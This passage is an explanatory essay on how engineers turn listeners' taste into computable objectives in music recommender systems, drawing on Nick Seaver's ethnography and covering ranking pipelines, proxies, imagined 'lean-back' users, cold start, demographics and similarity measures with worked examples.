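# How engineers make user taste computable in recommender systems

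## What computing taste involves and how researchers have studied it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Streaming services use these systems to pick songs and films, and social networks and news sites use them to order posts and articles. Modern recommender systems date from the mid-1990s. Ringo, an early one from the MIT Media Lab, recommended CDs to music enthusiasts. The anthropologist Nick Seaver recalls in *Slaps Roof of Algorithm You Can Fit so Much Taste in This*, an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet, that Ringo's users first had to put in a fair amount of work building a profile of their tastes. They also kept finding music in all the other ways they already had. Recommendations have since expanded from a corner of the screen to most of it. Seaver told the musicologist Allison Jerzak that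 an algorithm now influences basically everything a listener sees on opening Spotify.

Before a system can recommend anything, its builders have to turn what a person likes into numbers that a machine can optimise. Seaver named this work in the title of *Computing Taste* (2022), his study of the people who build music recommenders in the United States. What those people optimise comes partly from patterns in the data, since listeners do return to some songs and abandon others, and partly from their own decisions about what to record and what to count as success. It is hard to tell how much comes from each, even in a task as small as choosing the next song.

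### How a service picks the next song

When a track ends on a listener's personalised radio station, the service has to choose the next one from a catalogue that may hold tens of millions, according to Mei, Henkel and colleagues (2025) in *Semantic IDs for Music Recommendation*. It will only ever play her a small portion of them. Running an elaborate model over every track for every listener would take too long, so engineers divide the job into stages. Google Research's *Transformers in music recommendation* lists three for YouTube Music: item retrieval, item ranking and filtering.

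Retrieval uses a fast model to gather a rough set of candidates, perhaps a few hundred songs that resemble ones the listener has played or that similar listeners have played. Ranking is slower and more precise. Another model predicts what she would do if each candidate came on, based on her history of likes, dislikes and skips, which typically includes hundreds of actions. The model learns which past actions matter for the present choice. In InfoQ's (2024) example, a listener who wants upbeat music therefore gets upbeat tracks close to her usual listening. The system then combines its predictions for each song into one ranking score and sorts the candidates by it. Filtering trims the list, for instance by dropping a song she heard ten minutes ago.

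To combine the predictions into a ranking, a team has to decide how much each one counts, because the predictions alone don't determine which song should come first. Suppose the model gives Song A an 80% chance that a listener plays it to the end and a 2% chance that she presses "like". For Song B, the chances are 60% and 10%. A team that counts only finished songs would play A, while a team that counts only likes would play B. Most teams use both predictions, adding them up with a weight on each.

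Other products follow much the same design. For the Google Play app store, DeepMind (2019) described a candidate generator that can analyse more than a million apps, a "reranker" that predicts the user's preferences along several dimensions, and a final model that balances those predictions. Large language models have changed the components of these systems more than the overall design. According to AI Engineer (2025), YouTube's engineers have adapted Google's Gemini model to recommendation but still align separate versions of it to retrieval and ranking.

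Inside a company, the arrangement can be much messier. Seaver's *Captivating algorithms* (2018) describes a personalised radio company in California, which he calls "Willow". Its chief scientist, "Mike", had started out as the only person working on the algorithm. By the time Seaver met him, Mike ran "teams of teams" and the algorithm had become "dozens and dozens" of smaller ones. Each handled a different kind of evidence, such as the sound of a song or how often a user clicked. A master algorithm combined their outputs into an "ensemble" to decide what to play next.

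### What "preference" can mean

DeepMind calls its reranker a user preference model. "Preference" can mean at least four things, and a recommender that serves one may serve another poorly.

One kind of evidence about taste is what people say they like. Listeners press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, give a song four stars or answer a survey. These statements are deliberate, which is an advantage, but they are not very consistent. Experiments that Seaver cites found that people often rate the same item differently at different times.

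People's choices, such as playing one song through and skipping the next, are another kind of evidence about taste. They are plentiful and take no extra effort from the listener, but she can choose only among the songs on offer, and she may let a song finish because she is washing dishes. Seaver told Jerzak about a steakhouse with a baffling playlist, which turned out to be a Frank Sinatra station on Pandora, the online radio service. Nobody there ever pressed thumbs up or thumbs down. The station's log would show many hours of listening, but it is hard to say whose preference they expressed.

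What a person approves of on reflection can differ from both what they play and what they rate highly. A listener may play the same break-up song every night for a month and give it a thumbs up, yet still wish the station would stop offering it. Her plays and rating would suggest that she loves the song.

Taste is broader still. It includes a person's lasting likes and dislikes, how she came by them, and whom she shares them with. In another podcast episode, Sound Expertise's *Cracking Algorithmic Recommendation with Nick Seaver*, Seaver observes that naming a favourite band is a classic way of placing someone in a subculture. Race also shapes how people make and listen to music, so racial patterns appear even in data that contain only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model can use those patterns without any explanation of where they came from.

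The next-song system predicts users' statements and choices. Its builders must check whether either is a good guide to considered approval or to taste in the wide sense, or else assume that it is.

### Where the human decisions enter

Builders call a skip a signal once they interpret it as evidence of a listener's taste, and the interpretation can vary from one user to the next. Willow's system gave the same action different significance depending on whether a listener skipped all the time or hardly touched the interface. Signals for recommending music can also come from outside music. In *Zero-shot Cross-domain Knowledge distillation*, Ranganathan, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained ranking models for YouTube Music to learn from YouTube's video recommender, which operates at about a hundred times the scale. They used this approach because a service with little traffic has too little data to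 support a large model of its own. They acknowledge that the interfaces and prediction tasks of two such services can differ significantly.

A rule converts signals into a label, the value a model learns to predict. Suppose a song lasts 200 seconds and the listener skips it after 40. The label is 1 if the rule counts any play of 30 seconds or more as a "like", but 0 if it requires half the song, or 100 seconds. The same play would therefore train one model to predict a like and another to predict the opposite.

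Either label is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something the builders care about but cannot measure directly, in this case her enjoyment. The objective is the quantity that engineers train or tune the system to maximize or minimize, such as the number of songs she finishes in a session. A team also needs a success measure, which it uses to decide whether a change was an improvement and which may differ from the objective.

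*Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025) reports on A/B tests, which give random groups of users different versions of a system and compare the results. A new model raised total listening time on a large music platform by 2.26% and the likelihood of likes by 6.37%. The researchers called this, to their knowledge, the largest improvement in "recommendation quality" from any deep learning system in the platform's history. Equating more listening with better recommendation is a judgement, and a team that mainly wanted to introduce people to unfamiliar artists would have used a different measure in the same test.

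Engineers sometimes judge a change to a recommender by ear before they have any user data on it. Seaver (2018), in *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?*, describes "Brad", an engineer on the radio team at a company called "Whisper". Brad adjusted how much features such as popularity and tempo counted, entered some songs, and listened. If the station sounded good to him, he asked a teammate to try it. The rest of the team and their product manager tried it next, then the whole company and small groups of users. If those users listened less, the manager could reverse the change.

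### What it means to call a goal socially constructed

Calling a goal socially constructed means that people, tools and organisations shaped what the system optimises, and that a different group might have chosen a different goal. Seaver argues that many human decisions lie behind any decision that looks algorithmic, such as which error threshold to accept, which data source to prefer, or what counts as a good recommendation.

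Organisations, as well as individual engineers, influence how recommender systems are built. Programmers have a saying, Conway's Law, that software takes the shape of the organisation that makes it, so four groups working on a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) will produce one that works in four passes. Tools can have a similar influence, since a team that owns a good program for analysing sound has a reason to believe that sound is what matters. Users also influence these systems. In the interview *Nick Seaver on Dissecting the Algorithmic Organism* (Social Science Space, 2018), Seaver gives the example of people who like or avoid things on Facebook to steer the algorithm. Engineers have to allow for this behaviour even if those people are wrong about how the algorithm works.

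The claim does not imply that any goal would have done equally well, or that builders invent their data. Seaver told Jerzak that the man who designed Spotify's genre system knows he has made arbitrary choices and could make others, but also knows he cannot get just any result from the data. The clusters of songs in such a system reflect real listening, even when their names are odd. Seaver's doctoral dissertation, also called *Computing Taste*, places developers' own theories of musical similarity between the view that they construct an order and the view that they discover one.

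The clearest evidence that engineers construct taste would be two teams with similar data choosing different labels, or one company changing its goal while its listeners stay much the same. Evidence that engineers are constrained would be a goal they wanted but that the data or the users did not support. To find either kind of evidence, researchers need to watch people make these decisions, and companies do not readily let outsiders do that.

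### Getting close to the builders

Seaver did his fieldwork between 2011 and 2016, with most of the intensive work in 2014. His method, ethnography, involves observing people's lives over a long period and taking part in them. The companies had little incentive to let him take part, and their lawyers worried about what might get out. So he began by meeting builders at RecSys, the annual conference on recommender systems, at meetings on music informatics, and at music hackathons, where programmers quickly build things together. He lived for short periods in New York and San Francisco to follow the local scenes. He also interviewed some of the same people repeatedly over several years, which mattered because he found that first interviews tended to match what people had already told journalists.

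In *Care and Scale*, Seaver says he gained access to a company, Whisper, after someone who kept running into him at conferences asked whether he would like to study it. He spent three months there as an intern, sitting in on meetings, following the company's chat channels and interviewing as many people as he could. Over the whole project, he spoke with people at every level, from chief executives to summer interns.

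Whisper, Willow, Mike and Brad are all pseudonyms. *Care and Scale* refers to disguised people by first name only, while Brian Whitman, co-founder of the music data company The Echo Nest, appears under his real full name. Anthropologists commonly use pseudonyms, and doing so here presumably also made it easier for people with confidentiality obligations to talk. But it also means outsiders can't compare Mike's account of Willow with Willow's own papers or code.

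Seaver brought his method together in an article, "Algorithms as Culture" (2017). An introductory computer science course defines an algorithm as a sequence of well-defined operations, like a recipe, but the engineers Seaver met used the word more loosely, for various properties of a whole system. Carrigan's *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique* sets out the article's main argument, that researchers should therefore study algorithms as culture, as something that people's everyday practices make and maintain, instead of as technical objects that act on culture from outside.

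A way of thinking that many companies share leaves evidence in many places. The blog inkdroid (2018) highlights a tactic Seaver calls scavenging, which means piecing together hallway conversations, press releases, social media posts and off-the-record remarks. He took the idea from Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who could not enter American nuclear research laboratories and went instead to the restaurants and birthday parties of the people who worked there. Obstacles are data too, since researchers can learn about the business from who refuses an interview and on what terms others agree. Public statements need particular care. Nothing intrinsically binds an engineering team to the company's founder or to the intern who runs its social media, as a passage Carrigan quotes points out, so "Spotify believes" is usually a poor summary of what people there think. Seaver also liked to ask people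 to explain techniques he already understood. People use comparisons when they teach, and his interviewees likened their work to gardening, plumbing, architecture and policing.

He came to think that outsiders overrate the value of access. He told Sound Expertise that once inside, he found people, further barriers to access and more secrets, but no algorithm. A detail such as the weight on one signal might change by the next day, or differ between countries and test groups. His work therefore describes in depth how builders think but gives little detail on any particular formula.

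### What the evidence leaves out

Seaver insists that fieldwork among builders cannot show what their systems do to listeners. An engineer may build an idea about taste into a system, but that does not mean the system makes the idea come true. The fieldwork is also now a decade old and predates the language-model recommenders at YouTube.

Reviewers of the book have raised other limits. Huang (2024) notes that music is a specific case, that chief executives' views may differ from those of engineers and product managers, and that the book could say more about hierarchy and power inside the companies. This last gap matters for understanding how goals are chosen, because disagreements between managers and engineers partly decide them. Billesbach (2024), in *Tailors of taste*, objects that Seaver covers only what his subjects understand themselves to be doing, so economic pressure appears only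 when they mention it. An engineer may sincerely describe a goal as a service to listeners when the company kept it for the revenue. This objection applies more to the book than to Seaver's work as a whole. His earlier article on "captivation metrics", his name for measures of how well a system keeps its users, connects them directly to investors' demands.

Other kinds of evidence provide some of the missing information. Interview studies of practitioners can cover more companies and job titles than one ethnographer can, though they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Published code can show which predictions went into a ranking score on the day of release, but it seldom shows who argued for them, and it may omit the data or the live settings. Company papers describe architectures and measured gains in detail, but companies choose which results to publish. Patents are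 even less reliable; Seaver calls them "little fantasy documents". Leaked documents can show employees arguing with no public audience in mind, but leakers also choose what to release. An engineer's account is much more credible when code or an internal memo supports it.

### The missing theory of taste

Seaver began his fieldwork expecting builders to have firm theories of taste. He assumed these theories would "map neatly on to techniques and data sources", as he writes in the preface to his book (quoted in Pleasants, 2024, *The Humans and Algorithms of Music Recommendation*). He expected builders who thought people liked music for its sound to analyse audio, and those who thought people liked what their friends liked to use social network data. He had also written grant applications on the premise that builders' theories shape how people listen through the systems they build.

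So he asked everyone he interviewed why people like the music they like. He told the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie in an interview for CaMP Anthropology (2024) that no one really had an answer. Usually they laughed and said something like "Who knows?" They reasoned that taste might work differently for different people, or for the same person at the gym and at the office, so they wanted a system that could handle whatever taste turned out to be.

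Pandora made one of the clearest attempts to base recommendations on how music sounds, but in practice it seems to have combined sound with other data. The company is famous for having people with musical training score each song on several hundred questions about its sound. Human scoring was slow, so Pandora trained models to predict some of the scores from the audio. It also held a very large number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People at other companies were sure that it used these for collaborative filtering, which means recommending from patterns of who liked what, without information about the items themselves. Seaver reports this as a rumour, but he understands that Pandora and all its rivals now combine many sources.

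He calls the result an "open plan", an infrastructure meant to assume nothing about why people like what they like. This openness gives companies a reason to collect every signal, since any of them might prove useful. But it has limits. Some developers raised the possibility of using race, since musical listening differs by race, but were wary of it. They worried partly about racial profiling, and they also felt that recommenders should free people from demographic categories. That second view already assumes that taste belongs to individuals and that categories get in its way.

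The laughter is weak evidence that a person has no view, because people act on many assumptions they could not state if asked. Seaver allows for this. His dissertation argued that theories of taste are embedded in these systems, and he says he worked out the "open plan" only in the last stages of the book. The two positions are compatible if the embedded theories are small and scattered, such as a rule that 30 seconds of play means liking or Brad's sense of when a station sounds right. In that case, a researcher will learn more about a company's idea of taste from its labels and tests than from asking its engineers for their opinions about music.

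This openness also suited the market. By the early 2010s, most of these companies were building for what Seaver, talking to Jerzak, called an "everybody kind of audience". He suggested that a recommender for one well-defined musical subculture could have started from something specific its members were looking for, though they might not have wanted a recommender at all.

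## Deciding who the user is and what they need

Before engineers train a model to choose songs, they have to decide what its listener is trying to do, even if the service is meant for everyone. The listener might want to discover a new artist or just have music on in the background. Engineers can't rely on data to make this decision, because their idea of the user affects which data they collect. A service for curious listeners needs a search box and rating buttons, so it will collect searches and ratings. A service for people who press play and walk away will mostly record how long the music played.

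*Overwhelmed, Alone, and Uncool*, Seaver's talk about how developers imagine listeners, describes how the typical imagined user has changed. In the mid-1990s, academic researchers designed recommenders for eager people with too much to choose from, such as music enthusiasts and business people overwhelmed by email. Developers now typically imagine an indifferent person whom a company might tempt into using its service.

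### The overloaded enthusiast

*GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) describes one of the first recommenders. It was built for Usenet, an early internet discussion system organized into topical newsgroups, and was meant to help people find articles they would like in a "huge stream" of them, using the opinions of other readers. Riedl and Konstan later reported a seven-week trial of an improved version with 250 users and over 20,000 articles, or roughly 400 a day. At that volume readers faced information overload, since someone who gave each article 20 seconds would have needed more than two hours a day just to find out which ones deserved reading.

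Ringo, the early music recommender from MIT, also depended on users who were willing to type things in. It compared each person's profile of interests with other people's, and its database of artists grew as users entered more information (Shardanand and Maes, 1995, *Social Information Filtering*).

Researchers soon applied the idea of overload much more widely. A slide in Konstan's *The GroupLens Research Project* (2001) names information overload as "The Problem" and lists too many research papers, books, movies and web pages, with Usenet articles last. But nobody tries to get through all the music on the streaming service Deezer, which holds over 90 million tracks and would take more than 500 years to play at three minutes a track. A Usenet reader could miss the one useful reply to her question, whereas a listener who never hears most of Deezer's catalogue may not feel she has missed anything.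 The size of the catalogue is a problem for her only if she wants to search it.

The services themselves had also assembled these catalogues and advertised their size. *Why the Next Song Matters* (2018) describes how the appeal of size weakened, and links the promotion of curation and recommendation to high user turnover, which threatened the economics of streaming. If so, the pressing problem for companies was that people were leaving, and too much choice was at most one of the reasons. The older justification persists in *Support the underground* (2021), where Kowald, Muellner and colleagues introduce music recommenders as a way to help users navigate extensive collections.

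Some assumptions about users are so widely shared that builders rarely discuss them. Seaver told Information Professional (2022) that music recommenders recommend recordings, since there is no such thing as recommending music in the abstract. He could imagine a Spotify full of tools for remixing songs, and thought the reason it doesn't exist was "not so much technical as corporate-legal". The assumption that users only want to replay finished recordings therefore comes partly from licensing.

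### Leaning forward and leaning back

By the early 2010s, the developers Seaver met usually divided listeners into "lean-forward" and "lean-back". Seaver told Jerzak that lean-forward listeners search, click and put effort into finding music. They want new and obscure songs, and a bad recommendation doesn't bother them much because they are exploring anyway. Lean-back listeners have music on in the background and don't want to get up and change it, so the system should avoid anything weird.

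Some developers used a finer scale. *How Technology Shapes Our Tastes*, Kommers's introduction to a podcast interview with Seaver, describes a pyramid with the "musically indifferent" majority at the bottom, "casual" and "engaged" listeners above them, and the "musical savant" at the top. An engineer whom Seaver calls "Peter" said that each of the four groups was "a different ball game". He also said that lean-back listeners, though low in the pyramid, made up most of the potential market and needed the most help, and that a company that captured them could make "the big bucks".

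This put engineers in an awkward position. Another, "Oliver", complained that "it's hard to recommend shitty music to people who want shitty music". He had his own idea of good music but accepted that his recommender should satisfy the listener's.

Liz Pelly, a journalist who has investigated Spotify, told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that the company's own research identified a similar kind of user. More and more users wanted something like Pandora, where they could press play and let music accompany part of their day. Spotify called this kind of user the "lean back listener".

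### Avidity, and why builders noticed it

Seaver (2021), in *Seeing like an infrastructure*, calls the underlying dimension avidity. He defines it as enthusiasm for music, shown by a willingness to put effort into finding something to listen to. The developers he studied mainly used avidity to explain how listeners differ.

People can be enthusiastic about music without putting much effort into using an app. A retired cellist might play the same recording of Bach's suites every morning and not open the app again until the next day. She cares about music more than most people do, but her log would look like an indifferent listener's. A bored teenager skipping through a party playlist would generate many more logged interactions. Seaver makes a related point when he writes that avidity, a concept that suits the data companies have, is what users look like "when seen through interaction logs".

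Thinking of users as less avid listeners also suited the developers. They were mostly white and male, but they thought their love of music was what set them apart from most users. Seaver argues that this let them claim elite cultural status and avoid talking about demographic diversity. A more charitable interpretation is that it could keep them from building recommenders for themselves. An engineer who judges a station by ear, as Brad did at Whisper, will probably tolerate stranger songs than his users will, so he may need to remind himself that they are less avid than he is. Both interpretations may be right, since the same belief could flatter developers and improve their work.

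### How a type of listener becomes a setting

Old programming documentation shows how an engineer could act on this idea. Other companies' software could request playlists from The Echo Nest, the music data company Whitman co-founded, and set a number called "adventurousness". In The Echo Nest's own code library, this number ranges from 0 for "old favorites" to 1.0 for "unheard music", judged against a catalogue of what the listener already has. A programmer could also set upper and lower limits on how familiar the artists were.

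The documentation for Echowrap, another library for the same service, gives the default adventurousness as 0.2. A programmer who left the setting alone would get playlists for someone who mostly wants music she knows. A programmer could also choose "auto", and the service would set the level from the listener's taste profile. For the spread of artists, the options were "focused" and "wandering". The default was "focused", which kept songs tightly clustered around the starting point.

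Suppose a listener's profile is full of well-known singer-songwriters of the 1970s. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose too that the setting is exactly the share of unfamiliar songs, and that a service uses 0.1 for lean-back listeners and 0.7 for lean-forward ones. Her next ten songs might be these:

| | Treated as lean-back (0.1) | Treated as lean-forward (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fleetwood Mac, "Dreams" | Joni Mitchell, "Carey" |
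| 2 | Carole King, "It's Too Late" | Judee Sill, "The Kiss" (new to her) |
| 3 | James Taylor, "Fire and Rain" | Karen Dalton, "Something on Your Mind" (new) |
| 4 | Joni Mitchell, "Carey" | Neil Young, "Heart of Gold" |
| 5 | Carly Simon, "You're So Vain" | Linda Perhacs, "Parallelograms" (new) |
| 6 | Neil Young, "Heart of Gold" | Vashti Bunyan, "Diamond Day" (new) |
| 7 | Jackson Browne, "Doctor My Eyes" (new) | Bill Fay, "Time of the Last Persecution" (new) |
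| 8 | Cat Stevens, "Wild World" | Carole King, "So Far Away" |
| 9 | Linda Ronstadt, "You're No Good" | Bridget St John, "Fly High" (new) |
| 10 | Carole King, "So Far Away" | Sibylle Baier, "Tonight" (new) |

Suppose she has a 90% chance of letting a familiar song play to the end and a 40% chance for an unfamiliar one. From the lean-back list, she would finish 9 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.4 = 8.5 songs on average. From the lean-forward list, she would finish 3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.4 = 5.5. But she would finish an average of only 0.4 unfamiliar songs from the lean-back list, compared with 2.8 from the lean-forward list. The lean-back list is better if she is cooking dinner, and the lean-forward list may be better if she sat down to find something new, even though her taste and the model's predictions are the same in both cases.

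A wrong guess about her type could also be hard to correct. The lean-back list gives her only one chance in ten songs to show interest in unfamiliar music. If the service then sets her adventurousness from what she has played, a history of familiar songs will seem to confirm that she wants familiar songs. The Echo Nest's "dynamic" playlists adapted to skips, ratings and bans, but that helps only if she uses those controls, which lean-back listeners by definition rarely do.

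Engineers call this problem the trade-off between exploiting what a system has learned about someone and exploring what else she might like. Seaver told Jerzak that an algorithmic radio stream may include some songs as tests. A system might play these only when its model predicts that the listener is in a lean-forward mood, and leave them out of a playlist for a romantic evening. If the model never predicted that mood for a listener, she would get few tests, and the system would learn little about the rest of her taste.

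### New listeners get the hits

All of this requires some history, which a new user doesn't have. Researchers call this the cold-start problem. Ringo dealt with it by having people build a profile before they received recommendations. That was reasonable when the expected users were enthusiasts, but a company that expects indifferent users can't ask them to do so much work.

Willow, Seaver's pseudonym for a radio company, had elaborate ways of tailoring its stations. Mike, its chief scientist, told Seaver that some listeners liked recommendations close to their original request while others were more exploratory, and that the system allowed for the difference. For people in their first week, Mike set this tailoring aside: "Fuck that! Play the hits!" He wanted them to come back, and spoke of getting them "hooked".

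The rule is a sensible bet when the company knows nothing about a listener. If a current hit would please 60 of every 100 new listeners and an obscure folk song would please 8, the hit is the better choice. A Willow user gave one clue to her taste by typing an artist's name to start a station, so "the hits" presumably meant popular songs that fitted her request. Even so, she learned little in her first week about how well the service could serve an unusual taste.

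This rule serves some people worse than others. Kowald and colleagues note that recommenders have traditionally served fans of mainstream music well, while people who like music beyond the mainstream rarely receive relevant recommendations. A jazz fan who hears a week of famous standards may leave before the system has learned anything about her. The people who stay will disproportionately be those who like hits, and their listening will help determine what counts as a hit for the next newcomer.

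Another reason to keep new users active is that those who stay and click leave more data from which to make recommendations. Seaver describes such users as "bigger in the logs". Users therefore get tailored music only after they have used the service for a while, and at first it treats them all much the same.

### From types of listener to types of situation

Developers were uneasy about dividing people up in this way. They saw recommenders as a way to introduce people to music they would never otherwise have heard, but they were deciding in advance that most people didn't want that. Seaver told Jerzak that they responded by suggesting that "lean-back" might describe situations rather than listeners. Someone may enjoy hunting for music in the evening but want it simply to play while she lifts weights at the gym, which Seaver notes is an ironic example of leaning back.

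To act on this idea, a company has to work out whether she is at the gym. Seaver connects developers' growing interest in context to this difficulty. In *Big Data, Context Cultures*, Seaver (2015) explains that builders of "context-aware" recommenders typically treat context as a set of sensor readings associated with a user's activity.

Ordinary listening logs capture only part of a listener's context. *Mechanisms of cultural diversity in urban populations*, a study of streams on Deezer, lists what the service records, including the date and time, how long each song played, the type of device and network, and the listener's city. These records are good evidence of when someone listened and rough evidence of where, but they don't directly show what the person was doing. A city-level location can't distinguish a gym from the office next door. The researchers also excluded streams over mobile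 networks, which people at the gym may well be using, because the location data for them were unreliable. An engineer could guess that someone who plays fast songs on her phone at six o'clock three times a week is exercising, but she might equally be commuting.

More sensors would improve such guesses, but they wouldn't settle what context is. The researchers danah boyd and Kate Crawford had warned that big data loses its meaning when taken out of context, and developers could agree while meaning something else by "context". Suppose two people play the same song to the end at six on a Tuesday, on the same kind of phone in the same city. One is making pasta, and the other has just come home from a funeral where a friend sang it. Their log entries match, so a developer would say the context is the same. For critics like boyd and Crawford, as Seaver reads them, context is whatever the numbers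 leave out, and it makes apparently identical numbers different. He argues that the methods people use to capture context also construct it, and he proposes studying these different "context cultures" instead of assuming that everyone means the same thing.

Developers' unease probably wasn't the only reason for the shift. Morgan Sung, who interviewed Pelly for KQED, said that after Spotify identified the lean-back listener, it changed its pitch from "a world of music" to "music for every moment". A listener with separate playlists for work, the gym and sleep has many more occasions to use the service. Moving from types of people to types of situation could both ease an engineer's conscience and increase listening, so it is hard to say which motive mattered more.

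It also increased the demand for data. Less avid users leave fewer traces, and Seaver argues that the idea of the less avid listener came to justify "increasingly rapacious" data collection. Readings from a phone are attractive because they require no effort from its owner. Spotify now also lets listeners describe their situation in typed or spoken requests, such as "upbeat hits for a workout", but this does require effort.

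Some definitions of context are broad enough to bring back categories that builders had hoped to abandon. *The relation of culture, socio-economics, and friendship to music preferences*, which compares musical tastes across countries, treats economic, linguistic and cultural factors as critical aspects of a user's context, so a listener's country and its wealth count as context just as the time of day does.

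### Is behaviour a fairer basis than demographics?

Builders had a principled reason to ignore their users' demographics. Seaver's 2012 essay *Algorithmic Recommendations and Synaptic Functions* compares collaborative filtering with the marketing methods it challenged. His example is a Norwegian firm, studied by the anthropologist Marianne Lien, that aimed a frozen pizza with a wholemeal crust and vegetable topping at women aged 15 to 40 who were concerned with health and appearance. A 30-year-old woman who wanted pepperoni didn't fit the plan. A collaborative filter would have ignored her age and sex and recommended what people with similar ratings had liked.

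John Riedl and Joseph Konstan put this case to marketing executives in their book *Word of Mouse* (2002). They called demographic profiling a "lazy, prejudiced philosophy", in a passage that Seaver quotes, and suggested that people would step outside their demographic groups more often if sellers encouraged it. The claim that the technique freed individuals from categories came to prominence in this book. Earlier academic papers had more often described the technique as a way to connect isolated users to a group by automating word of mouth.

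The claim is strong because two people of the same age, sex and race can have very different record collections, and a system that relies on what they play can tell them apart. It can also update its estimate when their listening changes, whereas a market segment stays the same until someone redefines it. The developers who discussed using race worried about stereotyping people, and a critic who wants recommenders to take race or gender into account has to explain how they could avoid doing so.

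But ignoring a category doesn't remove it from the data, as the racial patterns in thumbs-up ratings show. Gender came back in a different way, through the labels people used to explain a filtering algorithm's output. In a diagram that Seaver discusses, the algorithm had arranged films and users in a space, and people labelled one axis by gender and the other by seriousness. The algorithm could make recommendations without these labels. The diagram shows people using a demographic category to make sense of a method that supposedly had no use for one, but it doesn't prove that the algorithm had arranged the films and users by gender.

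Behaviour also depends on people's circumstances. A delivery driver and an office worker might love music equally, but the office worker can search, skip and save songs all day at her desk, while the driver starts a station in the morning and keeps his hands on the wheel. By the standard of avidity, he would seem less interested in music than she is, only because their jobs differ. An ethnography of developers can't show how often this error happens, because that would require listening data alongside information about people's work or income. It can show that the error would come from assuming that effort measures interest.

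At least one developer discussed listeners' demographics in public, although Seaver argues that builders avoided the subject. The blog Music Machinery, written by a developer at The Echo Nest, published analyses of how listening varied with gender and age, and another that compared regions using about a quarter of a million listeners with known zip codes. Some companies therefore held demographic data, which weakens any explanation of avidity based only on what the logs contain. The blog also shows that the silence Seaver encountered was a tendency rather than a universal rule in how developers talked about users.

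Developers knew that their backgrounds affected what they built, and they sent Seaver critical articles to read, including work by Crawford. Seaver told Jerzak that being reflexive didn't guarantee good decisions. When the developers asked how they differed from their users, they answered that they were really into music.

Seaver once helped evaluate algorithms at music informatics conferences by rating how similar pairs of clips sounded. He could easily tell an orchestral recording from classic rock, but he wasn't equipped to judge the regional styles of rap that he knew mattered a great deal to other listeners. A team of people like him could keep every demographic field out of its user model and still give rap fans cruder recommendations than rock fans.

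Much of the dispute comes from treating two uses of demographic data as one. A company can refuse to choose songs for a woman based on her sex and still compare how well its recommendations work for women and men. Kowald and colleagues did something similar for musical taste when they examined the quality of recommendations for listeners outside the mainstream. The builders' fairness argument is against using demographics to choose songs, not against comparing results between groups. Without that comparison, they can't tell whether a group of users who seem indifferent to music are just getting worse recommendations.

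## Representing people, songs and films as numbers

A recommender that ignores age and sex usually compares people by what they have played. To do this, engineers represent each listener and each song as a vector. At a music informatics conference in Miami Beach in 2011, Seaver kept hearing researchers talk about user, song, artist and album vectors. A graduate student explained to him that a vector was "just a list of numbers". A song's list might describe its sound, the people who play it, or both, and researchers could talk about vectors without specifying which. The source of the numbers matters because two songs that are close together on one kind of list can be far apart on another.

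### Counting who played what

The simplest vector for a song records who has played it. Take a service with four listeners and three songs, and write 1 for a listener who has played the song and 0 for one who hasn't:

| Song | Listener 1 | Listener 2 | Listener 3 | Listener 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is a vector. With only two listeners, an engineer could draw every song as an arrow on graph paper and see which arrows pointed the same way. Nobody can draw four dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two arrows:

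similarity of A and B = (A · B) / (length of A × length of B)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A and B have two listeners in common, so the top is 2, and their lengths are √3 and √2. Their similarity is 2/√6, or 0.82. A and C have one listener in common, so their similarity is 1/√6, or 0.41. A service choosing something similar to play after A would pick B.

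Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, as *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) explains, but when no entries are negative, the lowest value is 0, which occurs when two songs have no listeners in common. The same method can compare people: listeners 1 and 2 have identical columns, so their similarity is 1.

Now suppose the service records how many times each person played each song. Listener 3 has played A and C ten times each, and every other play in the table happened once. A becomes (1, 1, 10, 0) and C becomes (0, 0, 10, 1), while B stays the same. The similarity between A and C rises to 0.99, and the similarity between A and B falls to 0.14. The service would now play C after A.

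Both versions of the table accurately describe the same tastes, but when plays are counted, listener 3, who loves A and C, outweighs the two people who tried both A and B. Even if listener 3 had played A and C only twice each, C would be closer to A than B is, by 0.73 to 0.58. An engineer can defend either way of counting. Recording only yes or no treats a song that someone tried once like a song she plays every day, while counting plays lets a few heavy listeners, or one café with a short playlist, decide which songs belong together.

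Popularity can also make cosine similarity misleading. Suppose half of all listeners play one hit, half play another, and a quarter play both, which is what chance would produce. Two folk songs each reach one listener in 100, and one in 1,000 plays both, which is ten times what chance would produce. If the data record only whether each listener played a song, cosine similarity is 0.5 for the hits and 0.1 for the folk songs. For some of its song pairs, the Russian streaming service Yandex Music uses normalised pointwise mutual information, which *Sona Technical Report* (2026) defines. This measure compares how often people play both songs with how often they would by chance. It is 0 for the hits and 0.33 for the folk songs.

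Engineers also have to decide how much evidence a similarity score needs. If two obscure songs have only one listener each, and it is the same person, their cosine similarity is 1, the highest possible score. *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems* (2021) adds a constant to the formula's denominator. With a constant of 10, that pair's score would drop to 0.09, while two songs with the same 100 listeners would still score 0.91. The paper's stated reason for using cosine similarity is that it is simple and fast to compute.

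### Predicting what someone has not played

Recommending songs because the same people play them is a form of collaborative filtering. A more elaborate form, matrix factorisation, did very well in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It assumes that a huge table of users and items can be approximated by two much smaller ones. In *A Comprehensive Overview of Recommender System and Sentiment Analysis* (2021), one of the small tables holds K numbers for each user and the other holds K numbers for each item. The predicted liking is the dot product of the two vectors:

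predicted liking of user u for item i = p_u · q_i = (p_u1 × q_i1) + … + (p_uK × q_iK)

Nobody fills in these numbers by hand. A computer can start with random ones, compare its predictions with the recorded plays or ratings, and adjust the numbers to reduce the squared errors, over and over. The usual objective also includes a penalty on large numbers, so that the model doesn't fit every quirk in the data:

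minimise the sum of (actual − predicted)² + λ × (the sum of all squared entries in the user and item vectors)

The engineer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty, and K, the length of the vectors.

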